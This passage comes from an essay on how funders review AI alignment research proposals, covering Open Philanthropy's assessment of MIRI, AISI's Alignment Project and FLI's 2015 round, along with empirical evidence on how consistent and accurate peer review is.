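Other exchanges support MIRI's claim that reviewers needed more discussion. The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why the authors had not used a simple standard algorithm. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make that algorithm fail. He had predicted this sort of complaint, because MIRI had borrowed a problem from online learning for purposes that specialists in that field don't share. An hour's conversation might have settled both points.

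Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, objected to the standard itself. Before the reviews, he wrote that techniques usable in a safe AI system would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with them too. On this view, judging results by how hard they would be for someone else to derive penalises the most useful ones. The objection has some merit, because finding the right question can be harder than answering it. However, simple ideas that turn out to be useless also look easy, and Yudkowsky gave reviewers no way to tell them from the useful ones.

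In its public response, MIRI called the reviews generally negative but most of the criticisms reasonable. It said that two of the criticised papers had led directly to logical induction. One paper gave a method that respects logical relations between statements, and the other gave a method that learns from patterns in what turns out to be true. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them produced logical induction. MIRI acknowledged that if reviewers had missed the papers' importance, its own explanations might have been weak.

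Soares thought most of the disagreement with the advisers came from two other questions, which reviewing the proofs could not settle. He was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI systems safe without a principled understanding of how the systems reason, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

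Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal. It felt that any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was arguable, and picked the one that best signalled its attitude. Much of its case for the grant did not depend on the papers. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, expected the grant to bring more people into the field, and thought MIRI might improve now that some of its staff were turning to machine learning. Open Philanthropy admitted that its assessment might be wrong.

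Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years. But in 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate and close to the level it had rejected. Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and at least one close adviser and the machine learning community generally considered him or her outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fitted that description as well and was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

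The advisers remained unconvinced, and on balance their opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. However, Open Philanthropy had become more confident that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

A funder can hold both views. Suppose success would be worth $100 million to the funder and failure nothing. If the funder puts the chance of success at 2%, the research is worth $2 million, and a $3.75 million grant is a poor bet. If a favourable review raises that estimate to 5%, the research is worth $5 million, and the grant is a good bet even though the research has a 95% chance of failing. The sceptical advisers could therefore be right that the research will probably fail but wrong about the grant.

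A funder who accepts this argument may be tempted to keep asking reviewers until one is enthusiastic. If each of twelve reviewers has an independent 10% chance of loving a mediocre paper, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The 2017 case differs somewhat, because most of the earlier reviewers had never assessed logical induction. But its weight as evidence still depends on how many other people Open Philanthropy asked about the result, and the 2017 write-up gives no number.

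Good Ventures later gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, for research, workshops, internships and a summer programme. MIRI has since put public communication and policy ahead of research. It could have done so because the research failed or because it no longer expected to finish in time, so the change doesn't show that the advisers were right.

The advisers' warning about deep learning looks stronger now than it did in 2016, because companies use deep learning to build their most capable systems. But the warning doesn't address the concern of Soares, who expected that early advanced systems would probably be hard to understand in a principled way and thought this was the danger. If he was right, the success of deep learning made MIRI's kind of theory harder to apply without making MIRI's worry less serious.

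### Competence or shared assumptions?

The four advisers differed in their opinions of MIRI. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply than the others and see better how MIRI's work could help. Soares had expected Christiano to be the one adviser who understood why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty.

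Christiano's optimism may have led him to learn more about the subject, rather than resulting from what he learned. People who spend years on an unusual problem mostly found it promising to begin with, while those who thought it hopeless left to do something else. He had also written a paper with MIRI researchers. With only four advisers, one of whom knew the subject best, nobody can tell which explanation is right by comparing the advisers.

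Seeing whether a sceptic's view changes with learning more would be more informative, and Dewey's 100 hours come closest to such a test. After them, Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced of the research's value, despite what it called a great deal of effort to understand the case for it. This counts against the idea that anyone who understood MIRI's work would come to share its hopes, though 100 hours is little compared with years. The adviser who reviewed the online learning paper did move slightly towards MIRI's view. After talking to the other reviewers, the adviser added a note explaining a link between logical uncertainty and safety that he or she had not fully appreciated, but still rated the paper as no more promising than other work.

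The sceptics also shared assumptions. As MIRI noted, all four advisers had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on safety problems in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said that it was interested in funding related work. Open Philanthropy and its advisers shared an intuition that safety research does best when it stays close to the latest AI research, and MIRI's agenda was far from it. In the published reviews, the adviser who assessed the online learning paper listed several approaches that seemed better, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, but admitted that the list was very biased.

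The advisers' opinions can still be honest and useful. Researchers work on what they think is promising, so anyone who knows enough to judge an agenda will usually have joined it or chosen a different one. But a funder shouldn't count four sceptical advisers as four independent judgements when they share the same view of how safety research should proceed. A theorist from outside both groups might have been more informative than a fifth adviser from machine learning.

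### Who vouches for the adviser?

Open Philanthropy trusted the 2017 reviewer partly because an adviser did. That required a reason to trust the adviser, but a program officer who cannot judge the reviewer's mathematics probably cannot judge all of the adviser's either. The officer may rely on the adviser's reputation, but that consists of other researchers' opinions, and the officer needs a reason to trust those researchers too.

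The reviewer's reputation in machine learning was a partial outside check on his or her competence, because it didn't depend on Open Philanthropy's advisers. Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods depend on checks of this kind. But the machine learning community could confirm only that the reviewer was good at machine learning, and had no special ability to judge who could predict which theory would make advanced AI safer. The reviewer's interest in AI safety was a reason to think about that question, but it doesn't show that the answer was any good.

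An adviser's endorsement of a reviewer is stronger evidence when the adviser disagrees with the reviewer's conclusion. Shared enthusiasm would be an unlikely reason for a sceptic of MIRI to call the reviewer outstanding, but a more plausible one for Christiano. Open Philanthropy did not name the adviser, so outside readers cannot tell whether the praise came from a sceptic or from Christiano.

Advisers could also build a track record of the kind Goldman had in mind. Open Philanthropy asked Soares for odds before the reviews, and his odds were informative, especially where he was wrong about the HOL paper. It could have asked the advisers for similar odds, for example on whether researchers outside MIRI would build on logical induction within five years. A few dozen such forecasts would give a program officer some evidence about an adviser that did not come from the adviser's friends, though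 they would not settle what will reduce the risk from AI.

### How good was the procedure?

This was probably one of the most careful reviews of a single grantee. Open Philanthropy separated merit from relevance, sought opinions on merit from outside its own circle, and asked MIRI to predict the results. It published the external reviews of three papers and most of its advisers' reviews of them, which let Soares answer point by point in public. Because it was uncertain of its own judgment, it also funded research it doubted. If it had simply followed the majority of its advisers on the value of the research, the case for funding MIRI would have had to rest on MIRI's other merits.

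The choice of papers weakened the review. Soares wrote that he had counted the two criticised papers on logical uncertainty as a single result, and that his original list included another paper, on the grain of truth problem in game theory. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good external review, well above his odds for any paper the reviewers read. Preferring papers by newer staff was a sensible way to learn what the next researcher would add, but it made the sample a poor guide to MIRI's best work.

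Logical induction, the result that mattered most in the end, had no external review in 2016. Open Philanthropy could hardly have sent the result to reviewers, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality, but it could have waited until others could read the paper. MIRI was already writing the result up when the grant was announced in September. A one-year grant was a reasonable alternative, since it supported MIRI in the meantime.

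The 2017 decision is harder to check than the one it replaced. Anyone can read the unfavourable reviews behind the $500,000 grant and see where the reviewers were unsure or made mistakes. The favourable review behind most of the increase to $3.75 million is private, so outsiders can't see whether its author answered the earlier objections or just didn't share them. Open Philanthropy had already published anonymous reviews in 2016, and with the reviewer's permission it could have published this one the same way, which would have preserved the anonymity that reviewers may need to be frank.

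## Panels of peer reviewers

Open Philanthropy needed more than 300 hours to review one grantee. A funder with hundreds of applicants can't do that for each one. Such a funder usually has a few people read short applications and reject most, then sends the rest to a panel of researchers. AISI ran the first round of its Alignment Project this way in 2025 and 2026.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

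Suppose the two economists apply to extend Carroll's result on contracts. Their expression of interest can have up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. They also list five earlier publications or other outputs that bear on the project. Staff check that they are eligible, and then an AISI expert called a Research Sponsor judges the text on five criteria, which AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains roughly as follows:

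- Relevance: the applicants define their problem well, and solving it would advance AISI's research priorities.
- Feasibility: the method could work within the time and budget.
- Innovation: the project goes beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
- Actionability: it has tangible outputs and a route by which companies, regulators or other researchers could use them.
- Capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

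A successful application must pass all five criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Polanyi let great accuracy make up for a dull subject, but under this rule an excellent theorem with no obvious use should fail on actionability. Even a proposal with a 90% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, has only a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of passing all five. At 80% each, the chance falls to 33%. But AISI also told applicants that it evaluated expressions of interest "holistically", so its readers may have applied the rule less strictly.

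If the economists make the shortlist, they work with a Research Sponsor for about four weeks on the scope, method, risks and budget. A sponsor who knows how companies train models could be very useful, since that is what the economists are least likely to know. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called advocacy bias, because someone who has spent a month improving a plan will probably want it to succeed. Expert reviewers assess the full proposal, and a board decides. Each funder may also score proposals by its own criteria.

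AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about 13%, and funded 60, which is 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applications. The 60 projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI rejected about 700 proposals at the first stage, and the expert reviewers and the board turned down only 41 more.

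The fund opened with £15 million and had £27 million when AISI announced the awards, an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, £15 million would have paid for only 33. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, had appealed on social media for more money, writing that he and AISI's Alignment Team had reviewed the applications, found about 100 very promising, and were £13–17 million short. If he meant the sum needed to fund all 100, the fund had raised nearly enough by February, yet it supported only 60. Either the panel thought less of the other proposals than the first readers had, or the projects grew more expensive while the sponsors helped to plan them.

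### One week for the first reading

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI had scheduled the first-stage results for 17 September. That left five working days for 800 applications, or 160 a day. Reading a 1,200-word application, following its argument, looking up the team's papers and judging it on five criteria might take half an hour, which adds up to 400 hours. Ten people could do this in a week if they did nothing else, or twenty if two people read each application. AISI could have started early, because applications opened on 30 July, but researchers tend to apply close to a deadline.

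AISI does not appear to have published the date it sent out these results, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept to the week. It had allowed more time for the same step in its Challenge Fund, a smaller grant programme that opened in March 2025. Applicants to that fund were to hear within two to four weeks, according to AISI's *Grants*.

The last stage seems to have run late. AISI had planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November, and its website still showed those dates in mid-December. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the end of that period. Successful applicants may have heard privately before then, and the coalition may have held back some decisions until the extra £12 million was certain.

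The table gives a rough estimate of the expert time such a round takes. The application numbers come from AISI, and everything else is a guess.

| Step | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 800 applications, one reader, half an hour each | 400 |
| Help from sponsors | 101 applicants, ten hours each | 1,010 |
| Expert review | 101 proposals, three reviewers, four hours each | 1,212 |
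| Board | Ten members for two days | 160 |
| Total | | 2,782 |

This comes to about 46 hours per grant, roughly three times the upper estimate for Coefficient Giving's technical team in 2025. More than a third of that time goes to helping applicants, which program officers also do but few people would count as peer review. The applicants probably spent far more time than the reviewers. If an expression of interest takes ten hours and a full proposal another forty, they spent about 12,000 hours, mostly on applications that AISI rejected without individual feedback.

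### Who the reviewers were

AISI does not seem to have named the expert reviewers or said how many of them read each proposal. For an earlier AISI programme, on protecting society's infrastructure from AI failures, the public research funder UKRI looked for reviewers through an open survey. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* invited volunteers who could assess applications between 28 November and 5 December. An open survey can find qualified people the staff have never met, but it also favours people who have the week free.

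AISI publicly lists seven expert advisers to the Alignment Project: three professors who work on computer science or machine learning, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a professor of psychology and neural science, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and the head of Redwood Research. None holds a post in economics, although AISI had asked for proposals in economic theory. The advisers' job was to guide the project's direction and research focus, and may not have included reading proposals.

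A second round might have corrected some of this, but none took place as planned. In February 2026 the government said it would open in the summer, and AISI repeated this in March. By August, AISI had decided it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, and it gave no reason in its notice. Irving and other members of the Alignment Team, which had run the first round, were by then founding Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group, as *Resolution (fka Sequent)* describes. Losing the people who had read 800 applications would make another round difficult, but this is only a guess at AISI's reason. The cancellation also hurt rejected applicants, because AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and apply again.

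### The Future of Life Institute's round in 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had run a similar round ten years earlier. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015, and FLI offered about $6 million of it in an open call. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the call as the first to seek mainstream academic work on AI safety. AI experts reviewed the initial applications, finalists wrote full proposals, and a panel met in late June to choose among them.

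Open Philanthropy was thinking of adding money, so Howie Lempel, its program officer for catastrophic risks, went through the first-round applications with help from its adviser Dario Amodei. FLI had polled its reviewers and given Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many applications were of high quality. Open Philanthropy also thought the applications were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. It pointed out that FLI was asking it for money and so had a reason to present the applications favourably. But FLI's reviewers may have had a lower standard for "high quality", and nobody had asked both groups to use a common scale.

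Representatives of Open Philanthropy attended the panel's meeting and concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on how much money Open Philanthropy added. It gave $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

| | FLI, 2015 | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Nearly 300 | Over 800 |
| Grants | 37 | 60 |
| Share funded | About 12% | At most 7.5% |
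| Money at the start | $6 million | £15 million |
| Money in the end | $7.1 million | £27 million |
| Average grant | $190,000 | £450,000 |

In both rounds the organisers found more good proposals than they could pay for and raised money to fund them. Whether a proposal was funded therefore depended partly on fundraising, not just on its quality. In FLI's round it also depended on the project's length, because Musk's money had to be spent evenly over three years and a one-year project left a gap in the later years. Open Philanthropy's grant filled some of these gaps, and many applicants agreed to spread their projects over a longer period.

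Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices and thought the panel had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. Its judgment was not independent, because it had taken part in the process and paid for some of the projects. It also described a problem that no panel could have fixed. On the advice of the first-round reviewers, FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants wondered whether so little money was worth the work. Several proposals from leading institutions that Open Philanthropy considered strong dropped out between the rounds, and topics such as deep learning ended up somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy never had a chance to ask these applicants why they withdrew. AISI, by contrast, told applicants that a larger budget would not count against them if they justified it.

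Grantees of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published 43 peer-reviewed papers by the end of 2016, according to its *2016 Annual Report*. This count is weak evidence of the panel's judgement, because nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have published with the same money. The panel did, however, back the group behind logical induction, the result that later changed Open Philanthropy's mind about MIRI. The report lists logical induction among the results of an FLI-funded MIRI project led by Benja Fallenstein.

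Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports the Alignment Project, also makes its own grants. Its two AI safety staff cannot be specialists in everything from cryptography to psychology, so for those grants they must either rely on outside reviewers or keep to fields they know. Joining AISI's coalition is a third option that takes little effort, because AISI's reviewers sort the proposals and Schmidt Sciences may still score them by its own criteria.

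### Reviewers who can judge only part of a proposal

Suppose a contract theorist gives the economists' proposal 9 out of 10 for its mathematics, and an alignment researcher gives it 4 because a trained model may not behave like the worker in the contract. The average is 6.5, the same as for a proposal that both reviewers found fairly good. The board should treat the two proposals very differently, because the first has sound mathematics that may be irrelevant, while the second has no obvious flaw and no great promise.

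A board that sees the separate marks can ask whether the economists could change their assumptions to meet the alignment researcher's objection. This is a good reason to have a board, and a reason for sponsors to raise such objections earlier. A panel could also assign each criterion to a named reviewer, as Open Philanthropy did when it divided merit and relevance in its review of MIRI. Letting reviewers skip whatever they feel unable to judge is riskier, as the NSF's experience with broader impacts suggests.

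### Marks on different scales

When more proposals pass AISI's criteria than the budget can cover, the board has to rank a theorem against an experiment.

A common statistical remedy is to measure each mark against the reviewer's other marks. If a reviewer's marks have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a mark of *x* becomes

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*.

Suppose a learning theorist's marks average 5 and an economist's average 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. The theorist gives the mathematician's proposal 7, and the economist gives the contracts proposal 8. The contracts proposal ranks higher on raw marks, but the mathematician's proposal ranks higher after standardizing each reviewer's marks, with *z* = 2 compared with *z* = 1.

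The reversal is right if the economist simply marks generously. If the economics proposals really were two points better that year, it penalizes the two economists for having strong competitors, and the marks alone are not enough to tell which is true. The adjustment is also unreliable when each reviewer reads only a few proposals. With four proposals and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the reviewer's average is 1.5/√4 = 0.75 of a point, which is large compared with the differences that decide close cases.

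Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods suggest a better remedy. The board could give both reviewers the same few proposals from a subject between their fields, such as the mathematics of auctions run by computers. If the economist scores these proposals two points higher than the theorist does, the economist is probably more generous, and the board can subtract two points from the economist's scores. This takes extra reviewing time and works only where such a subject exists. A simpler method is to divide the budget among fields before anyone reads a proposal, so that reviewers only compare work within their own field. But whoever divides the budget then has to compare the fields without seeing the proposals, and that is the hardest comparison to make.

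### Reviewers who are also applicants

Reviewers have a conflict of interest if they stand to gain from the decision or have close ties to someone who does. The problem is severe in small fields, such as that of MIRI's HOL paper, where only about 20 people are qualified to review. If eight of them have applied for the same money or work with someone who has, and half of the rest are too busy, six are left to review every proposal on the subject.

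A successful call makes this worse because it attracts the best researchers as applicants. A reader of Hazell's post guessed that about 1,000 people work full-time on AI safety. If that is right, and a quarter of AISI's 800 applications each named two of them, as many as 400 of the 1,000 were applicants in that round.

AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first quality review onwards, but it did not explain in its guidance to applicants what counted as a conflict or what a conflicted reader had to do. The usual remedy is for reviewers to stay out of decisions about their own and their colleagues' proposals. This does not fully remove the conflict, because all the proposals compete for one budget, so a reviewer who has also applied gains whenever any other proposal fails. Among 101 proposals, the gain is tiny unless the reviewer's own proposal is near the cut-off.

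Advisers and funders can have conflicts too. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Alignment Project's advisers, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that was among the first 60 grantees. Nothing suggests that he took part in the decision, and the project would have lost either good advisers or good applicants if it had excluded every group linked to an adviser. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and some of the research may show that an AI company's safety methods don't work. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection and would only pay for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. Joining late limits a funder's influence, but AISI's rule about separate scoring applied to the whole coalition, which had included Anthropic from the start. AISI does not appear to have said which funders used the rule.

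In 2015, Open Philanthropy dealt with its own many ties to FLI's round by disclosing them. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the round, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and five applicants were or had been associated with it. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its director, Soares, shared a house with Toner. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

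Disclosing reviewers' conflicts of interest lets readers discount a decision they distrust, but it doesn't improve the decision. A panel can avoid most of these conflicts by recruiting mathematicians and economists who have never worked on alignment and have not submitted a proposal. They can judge whether a proof is correct and new, but they are much less able to judge whether it would make an AI system safer. The panel therefore still needs some people who work on alignment, who are the most likely to have conflicts.

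### Rejections before a specialist has read the proposal

Only the 101 applicants who reached the independent panel benefited from its review. AISI's own researchers dealt with the other 700 or so, apparently very quickly. They knew alignment research well, but the applications also covered subjects such as economics and cognitive science. An alignment specialist may not recognise a new idea in contract theory from 500 words. The economists could fail on innovation because their reader had never heard of Carroll's result, or on capacity because none of their five publications mentioned AI.

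In FLI's round, Lempel and Amodei's separate reading provided a second check on the first stage, though they were mainly counting good proposals, not looking for good ones that had been rejected. AISI could give the first readers more time, as in its Challenge Fund, or send each application to a specialist in its field. At half an hour per application, specialist review would add another 400 hours, and AISI would have to find hundreds of willing specialists.

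Checking a sample would take much less time. Suppose AISI had picked 50 of the 700 rejected applications at random and sent each to an independent specialist, which would have taken 25 hours in total. If the specialists would have shortlisted five, the estimated error rate would be 10%, or about 70 good applications lost. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a dozen to 130. Even so, AISI would learn whether its first readers had missed a handful of good projects or more than it eventually funded. It could also see whether the mistakes were concentrated in the fields its own researchers knew least about, such as economics.

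## How consistent and accurate expert reviewers are

If AISI sent 50 rejected applications to specialists, it would learn how often the specialists disagreed with its first readers. Where they disagreed, the first readers would be wrong only if the specialists were right, and a second specialist might not agree with the first. Researchers have measured agreement by having two groups review the same work, and accuracy by following funded projects for years. These studies cover other sciences, mostly medicine, and the closest to alignment are two experiments on machine learning papers. Open Philanthropy's outside reviews of MIRI's papers are direct evidence about alignment research, but there are only three pairs of them, too few to estimate a rate of disagreement.

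### Two groups of reviewers, the same work

In 1981 Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon reported on a second review of 150 NSF proposals, 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them. New reviewers rated each proposal, about four per proposal as in the original round. The three researchers then ranked each field's proposals by the average rating from each group of reviewers. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. If the ratings had been random, half would have been. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate was roughly half luck.

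Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was an exaggeration. NSF officers also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they had a panel's opinion, which the experiment did not repeat. A move between halves was therefore not the same as a reversed decision. He also pointed out that the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66, and that counting the moves added no information to this. Some simple mathematics supports him. If ratings follow a bell curve and the two averages have correlation *ρ*, the share of proposals that change halves is

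arccos(*ρ*)/π,

which is 29% for *ρ* = 0.62. A quarter of the proposals changing places is about what a moderate correlation produces.

The machine learning experiments resembled real reviewing decisions more closely. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main competitive conferences, duplicated 10% of submissions and sent the two copies of each paper to separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. The reviewers didn't know the authors' names or that there was an experiment.

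| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 |

The last cell includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with 35% if each had accepted the same share of papers at random. Most of their agreement was about which papers to reject. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

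An earlier experiment at the same conference, in 2014, had almost the same result: the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), about half of the papers that one committee accepted in 2014 were also accepted by the other. That is twice as many as if the other committee had chosen at random, but still few enough that a rejection could reasonably be attributed to bad luck.

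Luck seems to matter more when fewer papers can be selected. The two 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, each about 3% of the total, and agreed on only three. AISI funded at most 7.5% of its applicants, so its choices may have been less repeatable than the conference's ordinary acceptances. The comparison is rough because the committees also chose the special presentations for their interest to a broad audience, and because they were judging papers on finished work rather than proposals.

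Some of the disagreement was about borderline papers. The rate of disagreement between the two committees falls from 23% to 16% if two kinds of split count as agreement: a marginal acceptance with a rejection, and a marginal rejection with an ordinary acceptance. Even people who knew the work thoroughly disagreed about its merit. When the organisers asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

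Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Chance would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the committees agreed more than they would have at random, but agreement was still low. Ethical concerns are different from relevance to AI risk, but judging either requires reviewers to think about consequences outside their research, so a funder should not assume that reviewers agree on relevance as well as they do on merit.

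Two studies of grant proposals found very different levels of agreement between reviewers. In 2018, a team led by Elizabeth Pier at UW–Madison simulated an NIH review in detail and found no agreement between reviewers who scored the same proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, which covers a European programme that funds researchers' training and mobility, reports very high agreement, even before the reviewers met to discuss their marks.

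Agreement can mean that reviewers give each proposal similar marks, or that they rank the proposals in a similar order. Suppose three reviewers give every proposal either 8 or 9 out of 10, at random. Their marks are always close, but their rankings match only by chance, so the marks are useless for choosing between proposals. This can easily happen when nearly all the proposals are good, and the European analysis suggests that strong proposals were part of the reason for the high agreement. A funder choosing among good proposals should care whether reviewers rank them similarly.

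Greater expertise doesn't necessarily make reviewers agree more often. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer proposals but only 33–35% of the best ones. The figures were about the same for pairs with more expertise and pairs with less.

### How many reviews an average needs

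In the largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They estimated the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the applications rather than from the reviewers and the circumstances. Reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

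Averaging several reviews improves this, because the reviewers' separate errors partly cancel out. Let *r* be the reliability of one review, and scale the marks so that their total variance is 1. The applications then account for a variance of *r* and the reviewers' errors for 1 − *r*. If the errors are independent, averaging *k* reviews divides their variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

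*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For *r* = 0.2 and two reviews, it gives 0.4/1.2 ≈ 0.33. The table applies it to the 800 applications in AISI's first round, at half an hour per review.

| Reviews per application | Reliability of the average | Reviews in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 800 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1,600 | 800 |
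| 4 | 0.50 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 9,600 | 4,800 |

Statisticians often call a reliability of 0.75 good. The Norwegian funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it, but they used three to five.

The older experiments give similar values when the formula is used in reverse, to calculate the reliability of one review from the correlation between two averages. At the NSF, four reviews per proposal and a correlation of about 0.62 imply a reliability of 0.29. At NeurIPS, the first scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.575, which implies a reliability of 0.25 with four reviewers and 0.31 with three. A single review of an alignment proposal is probably not much more reliable than this, because the proposals come from so many fields.

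A funder could give each of the 800 proposals two reviews, then give ten more to the 100 nearest the cut-off. That would take 2,600 reviews, compared with 9,600 if every proposal got twelve. But two reviews have a reliability of only 0.33, so some good proposals would get two poor marks and fall too far below the cut-off to get the extra reviews.

Correcting for strict and generous markers would help little. Hesselberg and colleagues found that consistent differences between reviewers accounted for 3% of the variation in how much they disagreed. If the funders had standardised every reviewer's marks, disagreement would have fallen by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular proposals. Standardising marks could matter more on an alignment panel, where reviewers from different disciplines may never have compared standards.

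In the Norwegian study, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Specialists may see more points on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Both effects are small, and the study was not a randomised experiment. Still, giving reviewers more time per proposal may make their reviews more consistent, even where more expertise does not.

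### Do better scores lead to better research?

Reviewers can be consistent and wrong, so a funder also needs to know whether the projects reviewers prefer turn out better. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of 137,215 research grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score from its review committee, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years and the citations those papers received up to 2013.

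Established scientists get better scores and more citations, so a correlation between the two might only show that reviewers recognise famous names. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, citations, grants, degrees and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten points, was still associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. Without the controls for the applicant, the difference in citations was 20%. So reviewers probably learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' publication lists.

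Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

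The two conclusions are closer than they look. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43. The standard deviation between grants was 574, so that difference accounts for only (43/574)² ≈ 0.6% of the variance, which is about as little as Fang, Bowen and Casadevall found. Gaining 15% more citations would still be useful to a funder that makes hundreds of grants, but an applicant can learn almost nothing from the score about whether one project will succeed.

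Both studies include only funded grants, so they can't show how well reviewers spot bad proposals. Reviewers' agreement on poor proposals suggests that this may be their main strength. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. They criticize how reviewers choose between sound proposals, which is also the choice AISI's board had to make.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of success. The scientists who cite a paper belong to the same community as the reviewers who approved the grant, so both may follow the same fashion. Citations are a worse measure for alignment research because they may not reflect whether the work makes AI systems safer. For example, a method that AI companies use to prevent an accident may receive few citations. The NIH results are therefore some evidence that scientists can judge scientific merit in advance,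 but hardly any evidence that they can judge relevance.

### Reviewers who know the subject best

Polanyi expected scientists to judge best in their own field and reasonably well in the fields next to it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how closeness to a subject affects a reviewer's scores. They ran a grant competition at an American medical school for research on diseases of the endocrine system. The 142 reviewers were all accomplished medical researchers, but only some had worked on these diseases. Each scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or how others had scored them.

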